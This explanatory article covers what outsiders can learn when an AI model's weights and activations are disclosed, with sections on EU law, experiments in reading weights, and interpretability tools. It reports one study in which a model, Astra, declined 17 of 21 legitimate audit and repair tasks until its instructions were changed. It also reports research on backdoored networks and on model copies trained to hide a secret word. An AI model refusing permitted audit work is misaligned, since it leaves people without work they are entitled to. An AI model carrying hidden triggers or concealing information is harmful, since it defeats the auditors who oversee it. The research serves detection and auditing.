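# What outsiders learn when a model's internals are disclosed

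## What a model's internals are and which outsiders ask to see them

Most people who deal with an artificial intelligence (AI) model see only what they give it and what it returns, such as a question and a reply, or their personal details and a decision. To produce that output, the model computes a great many other numbers, using an even larger stock of numbers that the developer usually keeps on its own servers. Engineers call all these numbers the model's internals. Developers have commercial and security reasons to keep them private, while regulators, courts, researchers and people who receive unfavourable automated decisions have reasons to see them. The matter now has legal force in the European Union, where the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and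 transparency requirements* (2026).

What an outsider learns from a look inside depends on which numbers change hands and on what the outsider wants to know.

### How a network turns an input into an output

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a long chain of multiplications and additions. A toy version fits on three lines. Suppose a phone company scores applicants on two facts, their monthly income in thousands of euros and the number of payments they have missed. The network first computes two intermediate numbers, a and b, and then combines them:

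a = max(0, 1 × income − 1 × missed)

b = max(0, 2 × missed − 0.5 × income)

score = 1.5 × a − 1 × b

The expression max(0, …) replaces any negative result with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole chain would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however long it was. An applicant with an income of 4 and two missed payments gets a = 2, b = 2 and a score of 1. If the company accepts only scores of 3 or above, it rejects this applicant.

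The six multipliers (1, −1, 2, −0.5, 1.5 and −1) are the **weights**, or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs past cases through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The weights don't change after training, so the network scores every applicant with the same six.

The intermediate numbers a and b are the **activations**, or hidden states, computed for one applicant. With the same weights, someone with the same income and no missed payments gets different values for both, a = 4 and b = 0, and a score of 6.

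A **gradient** is the rate at which one number in the chain changes when another changes slightly. For the first applicant, the gradient of the score with respect to missed payments is −3.5. One fewer missed payment would raise the score from 1 to 4.5, and the company would accept. A gradient is reliable only near the point where it is calculated. For two fewer missed payments, the same gradient gives a score of 8, but the true score is 6 because b reaches zero along the way and stops falling. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. An investigator can also take them with respect to the inputs or the activations, to see which of these a result depends on.

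A large language model, the kind that runs a chatbot, does the same sort of arithmetic on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on a family of such models, reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and an average of just under four characters per token in English text. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an "attention" step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a "feed-forward" step then works on each token's list separately. Both steps add their results to the list, which then goes to the next layer. Researchers call this running list the residual stream, and it is the main stream of activations between layers.

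After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list for the latest token into 128,000 scores, called **logits**, one for every token that could come next. To turn these into probabilities, the software raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds.

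Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, gives a sense of scale. Newer models have overtaken it, but its dimensions are public. A copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lists 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. Each token therefore produces 80 × 8,192, or about 655,000, numbers in the residual stream between layers, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of English, produces about 655 million. These counts exclude the numbers computed inside the layers. The feed-forward step alone expands each token's list to 28,672 numbers in every layer, which adds about 2.3 million per token. The model has about 70 billion weights and uses all of them for every token, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* notes.

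Weights also last longer than activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence an AI system leaves by how quickly it disappears. Activations disappear first, because the chip may overwrite them within a single request, and recovering them usually takes recording equipment that someone set up beforehand. Weights disappear second to last. A regulator who wants the activations behind a harmful answer from three months ago will probably find that nobody kept them. Someone who holds the weights can recompute them almost exactly, but only with the same version of the model and the complete text it processed, including any hidden instructions and any documents the system fetched.

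### How far inside an outsider can get

Outsiders usually get partial access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access into three levels.

- **Black-box access** lets someone send inputs and read outputs. The outputs sometimes include the model's written reasoning, and a developer may add special versions of the model, such as one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. All of that is still text in and text out.
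- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits or some activations. It may also let the outsider train the model further on chosen examples.
- **White-box access** gives the full internals and the ability to change them. An investigator can overwrite an activation halfway up the stack and watch what happens to the answer, compute gradients, or retrain the model towards any goal.

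Outsiders can run white-box experiments through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so they don't need their own copy. But Charnock and colleagues report that companies often give outside evaluators only black-box access.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who has a deployed system's records (its logs, prompts and histories of actions) but cannot see the model's internals. By the definitions above, that investigator has black-box access plus records. Their running example suggests that these records can matter a great deal. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer, with the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm uses its logs to rule out some other causes and reaches medium confidence. A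 regulator with only the outputs can show that the harm was systematic, but cannot tell whether it came from the model or from what people fed into it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the incident, so these confidence levels are their judgement of what each kind of access supports, not experimental results.

### Numbers and statements about numbers

None of the material described so far is in words. An activation can be a column of 8,192 decimals, and in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call activations "opaque to a human reader". To get something readable, somebody has to produce a **derived explanation**, which is a statement in words, features or examples about what the model does.

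A tool from the AI company Anthropic takes the list of activations at a single token and generates a paragraph of text about it. When Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the tool's paragraph for the end of that line referred repeatedly to a rabbit. The model had not yet produced any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". The tool also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, includes an example in which the generated text quotes a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Researchers call a fluent false claim like this a confabulation. They call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model computed, whether or not it sounds plausible.

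A derived explanation does not have to start from internals. Anyone who can query the toy network twice can produce the explanation "With one missed payment fewer, you would have got the contract" without seeing its weights. Recipients who ask for "transparency" may therefore want the internals themselves, which are exact but have to be interpreted, or a readable explanation that someone still has to check.

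### Three recipients, three questions

An **affected person** is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of a model's output. Like an ordinary user puzzled by an answer, that person wants to know why a particular input led to a particular result and what would change that result. Uber drivers have sought this kind of answer. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) recounts how they used requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work. A driver or loan applicant has no use for 655 million activations. In the toy case, a true sentence about missed payments is enough.

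An **auditor** wants to know whether the model has a fault, such as a bias, a dangerous ability or a hidden behaviour that someone planted. The auditor may be a regulator, an independent testing group or an expert witness. The fault could appear on any input the model might receive, and there are too many to try. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 51 possible prompts of just ten tokens, though most are gibberish. Charnock and colleagues' main complaint about black-box testing is that sampling cannot efficiently cover so large a space, so the results depend on which prompts the tester happens to think of. Examining the internals might avoid this problem if a fault leaves traces in the weights or activations even while the outputs look normal.

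A **competitor** wants to match the model. Few laws give competitors a right to see anything, but material meant for others can reach them through a leak, a published document or a court file. Charnock and colleagues add a less visible route: an evaluator who works for several AI companies in turn can carry know-how from one to the next. Competitors also need to understand less than the other two groups. A rival with the weights can run the model the same afternoon without knowing what any of the 70 billion numbers does. An affected person with the same file gains almost nothing, so a disclosure can be far more valuable to a competitor than to the person it was meant for.

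### What the law currently demands

The oldest of the current demands comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions (privacy-regulation.eu). The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that merely sending them the algorithm is not enough. The right may shrink under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposed changes to its digital laws. According to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki reports on, the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the Commission was still working on its digital rules in late November 2026, and that its justice commissioner,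 Michael McGrath, denied that simplifying them meant weaker protection.

The AI Act instead gives powers to an authority. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission may evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It may do so when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate Union-wide risks. This power does not cover a narrow credit-scoring network.

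Courts have a third route to the same material. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products covers software and AI systems, and member states must apply it by 9 December 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024). Under the directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has shown a plausible case, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). California's 2024 law AB 2013 concerns only training data.

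| Legal demand | Who receives | What | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | The person whom the decision concerns | Meaningful information about the logic involved | An intelligible explanation |
| EU inspection of general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The model, including weights and running state | Working access, through an interface or on the developer's systems |
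| Court-ordered evidence in EU product cases | A claimant with a plausible case | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds | Whatever the court orders |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | A summary of the training data | A document on the developer's website |

Most of these laws do not require disclosure of weights or activations. The GDPR requires an explanation and AB 2013 a summary, while in a product case the judge would have to decide whether a set of weights counts as relevant evidence. The EU inspection power does cover internals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the details of Article 92, lets the European Commission request model weights and access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". For a language model, "system state" most naturally includes the activations, and the power to modify them is effectively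 white-box access.

### What a recipient needs besides the numbers

Running a model requires its weights, the code that describes how its layers fit together, and the software that splits text into tokens. To study the product that people used, outsiders also need the developer's hidden instructions to the model and the tools and documents attached to it, because two products with the same weights can behave differently.

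Outsiders also need computing power. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes. The H100, the chip on which Meta trained the Llama 3 family, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model fills most of the memory of two chips. Computing a gradient for every weight adds 70 billion more numbers. Turning activations into words can take more computation than running the model did. Anthropic's tool generates hundreds of tokens of text for every token position it reads, so a 1,000-token prompt yields hundreds of thousands of tokens of explanation for just one of the model's many layers. The tool also has to fit the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an auditor will often receive an altered copy of a familiar model, and that training a new tool for each copy would cost more than the audit. Auditors may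 be able to reuse the original model's tool instead. In the paper's tests, such a tool gave three different answers when applied to three altered copies processing the same text, so it was picking up something from the altered models and not just rewording the text.

Outsiders also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

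Internals are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. An activation of 3.7 in layer 40 can't be judged high or low until someone has seen the values at the same spot for other inputs, preferably ones that differ in a single respect. Weights, too, are easiest to interpret alongside an earlier version that is known to be sound. A developer can also release the weights but withhold data that would help to interpret them. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama 3.3, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry records that Meta has not disclosed what it trained the model on. A recipient who suspects that some behaviour came from the training data therefore has no data to check.

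All of this requires a specific question, such as "Does the score drop when the applicant's postcode changes and everything else stays the same?" An investigator can work out from that question which pair of inputs to run and which number to compare, and the answer could be no. "Is this model fair?" is too vague to determine which inputs to run or which of several hundred million numbers to record.

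## What can be learned from weights alone

In a network with even one layer of hidden units, no single weight has a fixed meaning. A recipient who has only the weights therefore cannot answer a precise question by finding the relevant numbers, such as the multipliers attached to an applicant's postcode, and checking how large they are.

### Many files, one function

For example, a network might have a hidden unit that computes tanh(2x − 1), where tanh is a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network then multiplies the result by 1.5. A second network computes tanh(−2x + 1) and multiplies by −1.5. All three numbers have the opposite sign, but because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the two networks give the same output for every x. Someone who took the 2 in the first network to mean that x raises the output would take the −2 in the second to mean that x lowers it,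 which would be wrong.

The order of the units is just as arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the final sum unchanged. A layer of 16 tanh units can therefore appear in 16! orders, about 2.1 × 10^13, and each unit can have either sign, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 combinations for each order. Together, these give about 1.4 × 10^18 different weight files for the same function. The phone company's toy network uses max(0, …), which does not allow sign flips but does allow rescaling. Doubling the two multipliers that produce a and halving the 1.5 to 0.75 leaves every applicant's score unchanged. Any positive factor works, so the number of equivalent files is infinite.

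Large models also compute the same function when the units within a feed-forward layer are reordered along with their weights. Each such layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 28,672 units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 115,000 digits. *Weight Space Representation* (Yang, 2026) shows that reordering has no effect on LoRA either, a method that adapts a finished model by adding small matrices to it.

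To learn anything from a model's weights, a reader has to work out what they do together. In November 2026, researchers began to argue about whether a language model can do this just by looking at the weights.

### The dispute over weight-space programming

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as plain text. Astra had no tools and could not run the network, but it correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99% confidence. The same post reported that Astra had repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model prone to getting stuck in loops, by changing 0.016% of its weights. Qwen's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues named the skill "weight-space programming".

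Honnibal (2026) was among the critics who replied the next day. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal sorted the experiments by method and found that Astra worked from the raw numbers alone in only three, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, Astra wrote Python programs, and for the Qwen repair it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal complained that readers would mistake two different techniques for one deep ability.

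Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, pointed out that the game networks were unusually easy to read because the prompt labelled each input by its role, such as "agent" or "moving objects", and its position on a 10-by-10 grid. The first layer's weights multiply these inputs directly. With five roles, 100 squares and 32 hidden units, that layer has 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights, so nearly all the weights can be laid out as labelled maps of the grid. Goedecke plotted them as heatmaps with three lines of Python. In the Breakout heatmap, the player appears as a horizontal line at the bottom.

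The answers did depend on the weights, though. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game test successfully, and that accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled within their matrices. The method also works without a frontier model. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a 17-gigabyte model that identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from the same prompts, though each answer took 46 to 65 minutes.

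A correct name can still come from a mixture of reading the weights and guessing, and Ahmed (2026) separated the two in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters and gave their weights to Claude Opus 5.5 as text, again without tools. Some of these networks had learned CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude named the collection with at least 90% confidence. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles had numbers that CIFAR-10 normally gives to animals. Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 now formed a group, which it could only have got from the weights. But it named the classes by their usual order, so all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong, including automobile and truck,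 which it took for deer and horse.

Claude's results were stranger for networks trained on less famous data. With 70% confidence, it identified a network as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog", when the network actually classified satellite images, with 99.57% accuracy. But it correctly calculated from a few running averages stored in another file that training had stopped after about three updates. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and on one model, so the error rates mean little. The renumbering result is still hard to dismiss. In that test, Claude got the grouping from the weights and the names from its memory of a public dataset.

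This combination is worrying for an auditor because the names were wrong on data unlike any public benchmark, and proprietary networks are, almost by definition, trained on such data.

Whether this counts as reading or calculating is partly a matter of wording, because a model can calculate a good deal without tools. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the raw colour values of a picture of a playing card as a long list of numbers, with no indication of the picture's width. Astra's best guess, the jack of spades, was correct. Astra had evidently done some computation on the numbers, even though no code ran.

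The results on language models matter most here, and they are the weakest. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, went through the released logs. In one experiment, Astra had to identify which of two copies of a 270-million-parameter model was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter the user. Given the weights and Python, it failed in all four attempts. After the experimenters also let it run texts through the models and see the attention patterns, which are activations, it picked the right copy in three out of three pairs. Maier notes that guessing would produce this result one time in eight. In a separate test on small text models, Astra used the weights and a method human researchers had already published to find the attention components that copy earlier text. Its list matched the measured one exactly. Mechanisms seem to be detectable from weights when someone already knows what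 they look like in numbers, and sycophancy has no such known signature.

### Seeing the weights or being able to compute

Liu and Yang, at Tianjin Medical University, set out to separate the two factors that the dispute had conflated. They simulated patients with a haemorrhage around the brain and trained networks to predict death within a month. Because they had written the simulation, they knew what each network should have learned.

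The researchers planted a threshold in some of the data. Once a certain laboratory value passed 6, each further point multiplied the odds of death by about 2.5, adding 0.9 to the log-odds. Other data contained an interaction, in which risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. A third group contained neither. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so a language model could not guess the answer from textbooks.

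Astra had to write a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. A run counted as a success if the surrogate contained the planted relationship with the right sign and at least half its strength. Astra worked under three conditions. In the first, it had the weights in the prompt and no tools. In the second, it had a calculator that ran code on the weights. In the third, the calculator returned only the network's predictions, and Astra never saw the weights.

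| Weights in the network | Successes without tools | Successes with calculator and weights | Successes with calculator, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | no runs |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | no runs | no runs |
| 2,817 (three hidden layers) | no runs | 6 of 6 | no runs |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | no runs | 6 of 6 | no runs |
| 38,401 | no runs | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

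With the calculator, all 39 runs succeeded, and Astra raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Without the calculator, performance was already unreliable at 3,457 weights. At that size, the interaction's strength in the surrogates ranged from zero to 2.4 times the true value, and individual runs took up to 62 minutes. When it failed, Astra said that it could not carry out the sweep of calculations it had planned. It had instead correctly computed the gradient for one typical patient and extended it in a straight line. A gradient taken where the laboratory value is 5 contains little information about a bend at 6.

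The symmetries did not stop Astra from reading the weights. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half of them, and Astra recovered the same relationships at almost the same strengths as before (2.44 against 2.35 in one network, 1.71 against 1.72 in the other). Rearranging the weights makes no difference to a reader that can do the calculations, so the limit is how much calculation the reader can do.

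The right-hand column of the table shows that Astra did as well with queries alone as with the weights, which weakens the argument that auditors need the weights. This is probably because these networks have at most 20 inputs and their predictions change smoothly, so an investigator can easily vary one input thousands of times while holding the others fixed and see how the prediction changes.

The same thing happened when Liu and Yang planted a bias. They trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients, as if families had taken dying patients home and nobody had recorded the deaths. The network's predicted odds of death for this group were about a fifth of those from a network trained on correct records. With the calculator, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three without access to the weights. It raised one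 false alarm on the correctly trained network, in a run with access to the weights.

With the weights in the prompt and no tools, Astra found the group in two runs out of three, but only after the researchers changed its instructions. Under a one-line default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often arguing that nobody can identify a distortion without a reference to measure it against. That is mathematically correct, but an auditor has to choose a reference and proceed. Adding a paragraph that told Astra to do this ended the refusals. An ordinary script found roughly the right group in less than a second using only predictions, but Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what kind of bias to look for, which a real auditor would not know.

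Repairing the network is the only task that requires the weights, and it was Astra's worst. When asked to raise the group's log-odds by exactly 1.6 and leave other patients' unchanged, Astra added 0.8 to every patient's. This minimises the largest error but is useless to a hospital. Given a calculator and a stated tolerance, Astra nearly hit the target for the group but also shifted other patients by about 0.2 on average, while a script did slightly better in 0.2 seconds.

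In the networks with nothing planted, Astra listed between three and eight "unexpected" relationships per run. All of them were real features of the network, and Astra stated their sizes correctly, but they were small effects of training on noisy data and had nothing to do with patients. Even a perfect account of the weights describes only what the network learned, so someone still has to check whether it is also true of patients.

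These results may not apply to a chatbot, because Liu and Yang used small networks, simulated data and faults of simple, known forms. They also mention a study by Nusrat and Nusrat on small radiotherapy-planning networks, in which a model limited to a fixed number of queries and no tools did worse than one reading the weights. They attribute the outcome to the budget for computation and queries, which seems right. The budget needed is easy to meet for a network with 20 smooth inputs but out of reach for the 10^51 possible ten-token prompts of a large language model, so access to the weights might matter there.

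### Training a reader for faults that queries miss

The clearest case is a **backdoor**, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who never types the trigger sees a normal model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) cite earlier work by Draguns and colleagues showing that an attacker can use cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient testing method will set off. Kabra and colleagues therefore trained a language model to look for signs of a backdoor in the weights.

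The reader is Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. The targets it reads are tiny transformers, the same general type of network as a chatbot but with one layer and about 2,000 parameters. A small trained layer converts each row of a weight matrix into a list of 2,048 numbers, the format in which Qwen handles a word, because printing the weights as text would waste space. A tag added to each list marks which matrix the row came from. Qwen receives these tagged lists, followed by a question in English. The targets kept changing during training so that Qwen could not memorise them.

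The first goal was to predict a target's output for a given input. Qwen began with the basic operation, multiplying a row of weights by a list of activations and adding up the results. Its accuracy stayed around 10%, the level of chance, for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. On the next task, working through a whole feed-forward step at once, its accuracy stuck at 45% because it had learned a shortcut. A transformer adds each step's result to the incoming list, and the researchers found that a reader who ignores the weights and looks only at that list scores 45.1%.

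Kabra and colleagues got around this problem by dividing the work between Qwen and ordinary code. Qwen performs only the multiplications by weights, one matrix at a time, in five passes. The code applies the nonlinear functions and the normalisation, and carries the results from one pass to the next. Accuracy reached 99% on transformers that Qwen had not encountered before. This shows that a language model can learn to extract numbers reliably from weights, though Qwen could not follow a network from end to end without the code. A conventional program that runs the target network is still more accurate, since it gets every answer right.

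The second goal, detecting backdoors, was closer to an audit. The researchers trained Qwen as an oracle to answer questions such as whether a network has dead neurons, using about 4,400 networks with harmless oddities and none with a backdoor. They then tested it on 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors. In a random pair of one clean and one backdoored network, the oracle gave the backdoored one the higher suspicion score 93% of the time for the standard attack and 81% of the time across a mixture of four attacks, some designed to leave fainter traces. The best hand-made statistic matched the oracle on the attack it suited but did no better than chance on two of the others, while the oracle scored between 74% and 89% on all four.

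That steadiness is useful when nobody knows what the attacker did. The false alarms are a bigger problem. At the setting that catches 94% of backdoored networks, the oracle also flags 20% of clean ones. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged models would actually have one. The targets are also so small that a tester could probably find the trigger by trying all 1,000 tokens in their vocabulary. Kabra and colleagues expect the method to become impractical beyond a few million parameters unless the weights can be compressed, and the models that people worry about have many billions. Reading weights directly would be most useful for large models with hidden triggers, but nobody has yet made it work on them.

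### What has to come with the weights

Most recipients will run the network instead of reading it, so they need its code and need to know how to prepare its inputs. With the toy credit network, a recipient who enters the first applicant's income in euros instead of thousands of euros gets a score of 5,997 where the company got 1. One who swaps the two inputs gets −7. The recipient couldn't detect either mistake from the file of six weights.

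Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, set out what an outside tester needs, based on an audit of models for electricity grids. These models estimate how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Apart from the trained weights, the tester needs:

- the exact preprocessing, meaning every step that turns the raw data into the network's inputs
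- the normalisation statistics, such as the averages that the developer subtracted from each input before training
- the order of the input columns
- a runnable path from a documented data file to a finished answer

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair's test was to describe the same grid in a different way and check whether the answer stayed the same. Renumbering the junctions or listing the rows of a table in another order changes nothing about the physics. They tried 13 such changes on 17 configurations, and every configuration failed at least six. For one published model, GridSFM-Open, merely reordering rows changed the cost implied by its predictions by a median of 23%. (The predictions also broke the physical limits of the grid, so this is a measure of inconsistency and not of money lost.)

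The problem came largely from outside the weights. GridSFM's preprocessing code computes extra features from the grid before the network receives any input, and some of those features depended on the numbering, partly because of an indexing bug. When the auditors replaced the affected features with versions matched to the original numbering, the discrepancy in one test case fell from about 30 to 0.00005 on their scale. An auditor with only the weights would have had to write new preprocessing code, and might have removed the fault without knowing it existed.

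### Code without weights

Developers also publish code without the trained weights. With only the toy network's code, a recipient could not tell whether a missed payment raises or lowers the score, because that depends entirely on the six missing multipliers. The same limit applies to published code for a ranking or recommendation system in which a trained network does the ranking.

An auditor who has only the code can still test the design by filling the network with random weights, as Peng and Jagadeesan Nair did for 15 of their 17 configurations. If the network then treats two descriptions of the same grid differently, the design does not guarantee consistency. For the two published models, they could compare random with trained weights, and the overall verdict was the same on all 13 changes. Someone with only the code would therefore have correctly predicted which checks the trained models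 failed.

That person would usually have underestimated the discrepancies, because training made them larger in 55 of 60 comparisons for GridSFM, typically by a factor of 7.5, and in 50 of 58 for the other model. A published design is evidence about flaws in the design, but random weights can't reveal what a model learned from its data, such as the bias against older women farmers in Liu and Yang's network, which understated deaths.

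### Whether one model descends from another

Weights are better evidence than any number of queries of whether a company trained its model from scratch or started from somebody else's. A network's units can be reordered without changing its behavior, so two networks trained independently from different random numbers end up with different arrangements, even if they behave alike. A developer who continues training an existing model changes its weights only a little and keeps the arrangement. If two large weight files agree position by position, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

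Comparing weights requires the right measure of agreement, however, as a dispute in South Korea showed. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that the Korean company Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm parameters and found a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections. Upstage was at the time one of five teams in a project to build independent Korean models, and DigitalToday reported that one team would be eliminated after a first evaluation due that month.

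LayerNorm is a step that rescales the activations inside a model, and its parameters are multipliers, one for each position in the running list. Ko's statistic was cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's entries. Identical lists have a cosine similarity of 1, and long lists of unrelated numbers scattered around zero have a similarity close to 0. But LayerNorm multipliers are not scattered around zero, because training usually starts them all at 1 and most stay positive. For example, in the lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.0) and (0.8, 1.2, 1.0), wherever one is above its average, the other is below by the same amount. Their cosine similarity is still 2.92 / 3.08, or about 0.95, because both lists consist of numbers near 1. Subtracting the average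 from each list first changes the similarity to −1.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made essentially this objection, calling the result a statistical illusion. According to Asia Business Daily, Kim added that the LayerNorm parameters in question make up about 0.0004% of the model, or roughly 400,000 of 100 billion. Upstage held an on-site verification meeting in Seoul, which KoreaTechDesk covered. A machine-learning researcher at the technology company Kakao also concluded that Solar Open did not derive from the Chinese model. The argument ended within days, and the science minister thanked both chief executives.

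Sionic AI then published a second analysis that accepted the main point. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that the average shared by all LayerNorm weights can dominate the calculation and hide the differences between models. It gives a similarity of 0.99 for the original argument. That figure is meaningful only when compared with the same measurement for other pairs of models, because if unrelated models also score 0.99, the test cannot distinguish a copied model from an unrelated one.

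The large weight matrices, which make up nearly all of a model, are a better place to look for copying. Their entries scatter around zero, so two unrelated matrices with a million entries each should have a cosine similarity within a few thousandths of zero, and a value of 0.9 would be very hard to explain without copying. A careful copyist could defeat even this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't affect performance, and an investigator would then have to match up the units before comparing the matrices. Distillation would leave no such similarity, because a model trained from scratch on a rival's outputs has its own weights.

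## How activations are turned into readable statements

Anyone who can run a model can record its activations for a particular input, such as one that produced a disputed answer. Researchers have five main tools for making these activations readable, ranging from a single multiplication to a pair of language models that produce whole paragraphs. The more readable the output, the harder it is to tell how much of it comes from the model being studied rather than the tool.

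### The logit lens

The logit lens applies a model's final multiplication to activations from a middle layer. The resulting logits rank the tokens the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. The method, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no training.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used the lens on copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, that they had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. Applied directly, the lens mostly picked up patterns common to all chat replies, so they subtracted the original model's average activation from the altered copy's and applied the lens to the difference. The secret word then ranked high when a copy was giving hints, but its rank was sometimes close to chance when the copy refused to answer or handled an unrelated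 request. The lens can produce only single tokens, and it misses anything the model stores in a form that its final step does not pick up.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests an activation for one property that someone chose in advance. To build one, a researcher collects activations from inputs with known answers, such as texts labelled formal or informal. The researcher then fits a multiplier w for every number in the activation, plus a constant b. For a new activation h, the probe computes a probability:

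p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training produced the multipliers (1, −0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.5. For the activation (0.5, −1.2, 2), the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.6 − 1.5 = 1.2, and the probability that the text is formal is about 77%. For (0.5, 1.2, 0.5), the sum is −1.2 and the probability is about 23%. A probe for Llama 3.3 70B would have only 8,192 multipliers, so it could run on every token with almost no extra computation.

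Probes can succeed for the wrong reason, because they can learn any difference that separates the training examples. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes to identify which secret word a copy of a model was hiding. Accuracy was nearly perfect, even on prompts unrelated to the word. But the 2,100 or so examples for each probe came from only 21 copies, and activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probes may therefore have learned to recognise individual copies. Only a test on copies absent from a probe's training data could rule this out.

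### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each pattern d, which researchers call a feature, is a fixed list of numbers as long as the activation, and each f is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training on a large collection of activations penalises the strengths, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. The output is a short list of entries such as "feature 4,127 at strength 3.2". To interpret it, a person or a language model looks at the texts where each feature is strongest and gives the feature a name. These names are guesses from examples, and some concepts have no feature.

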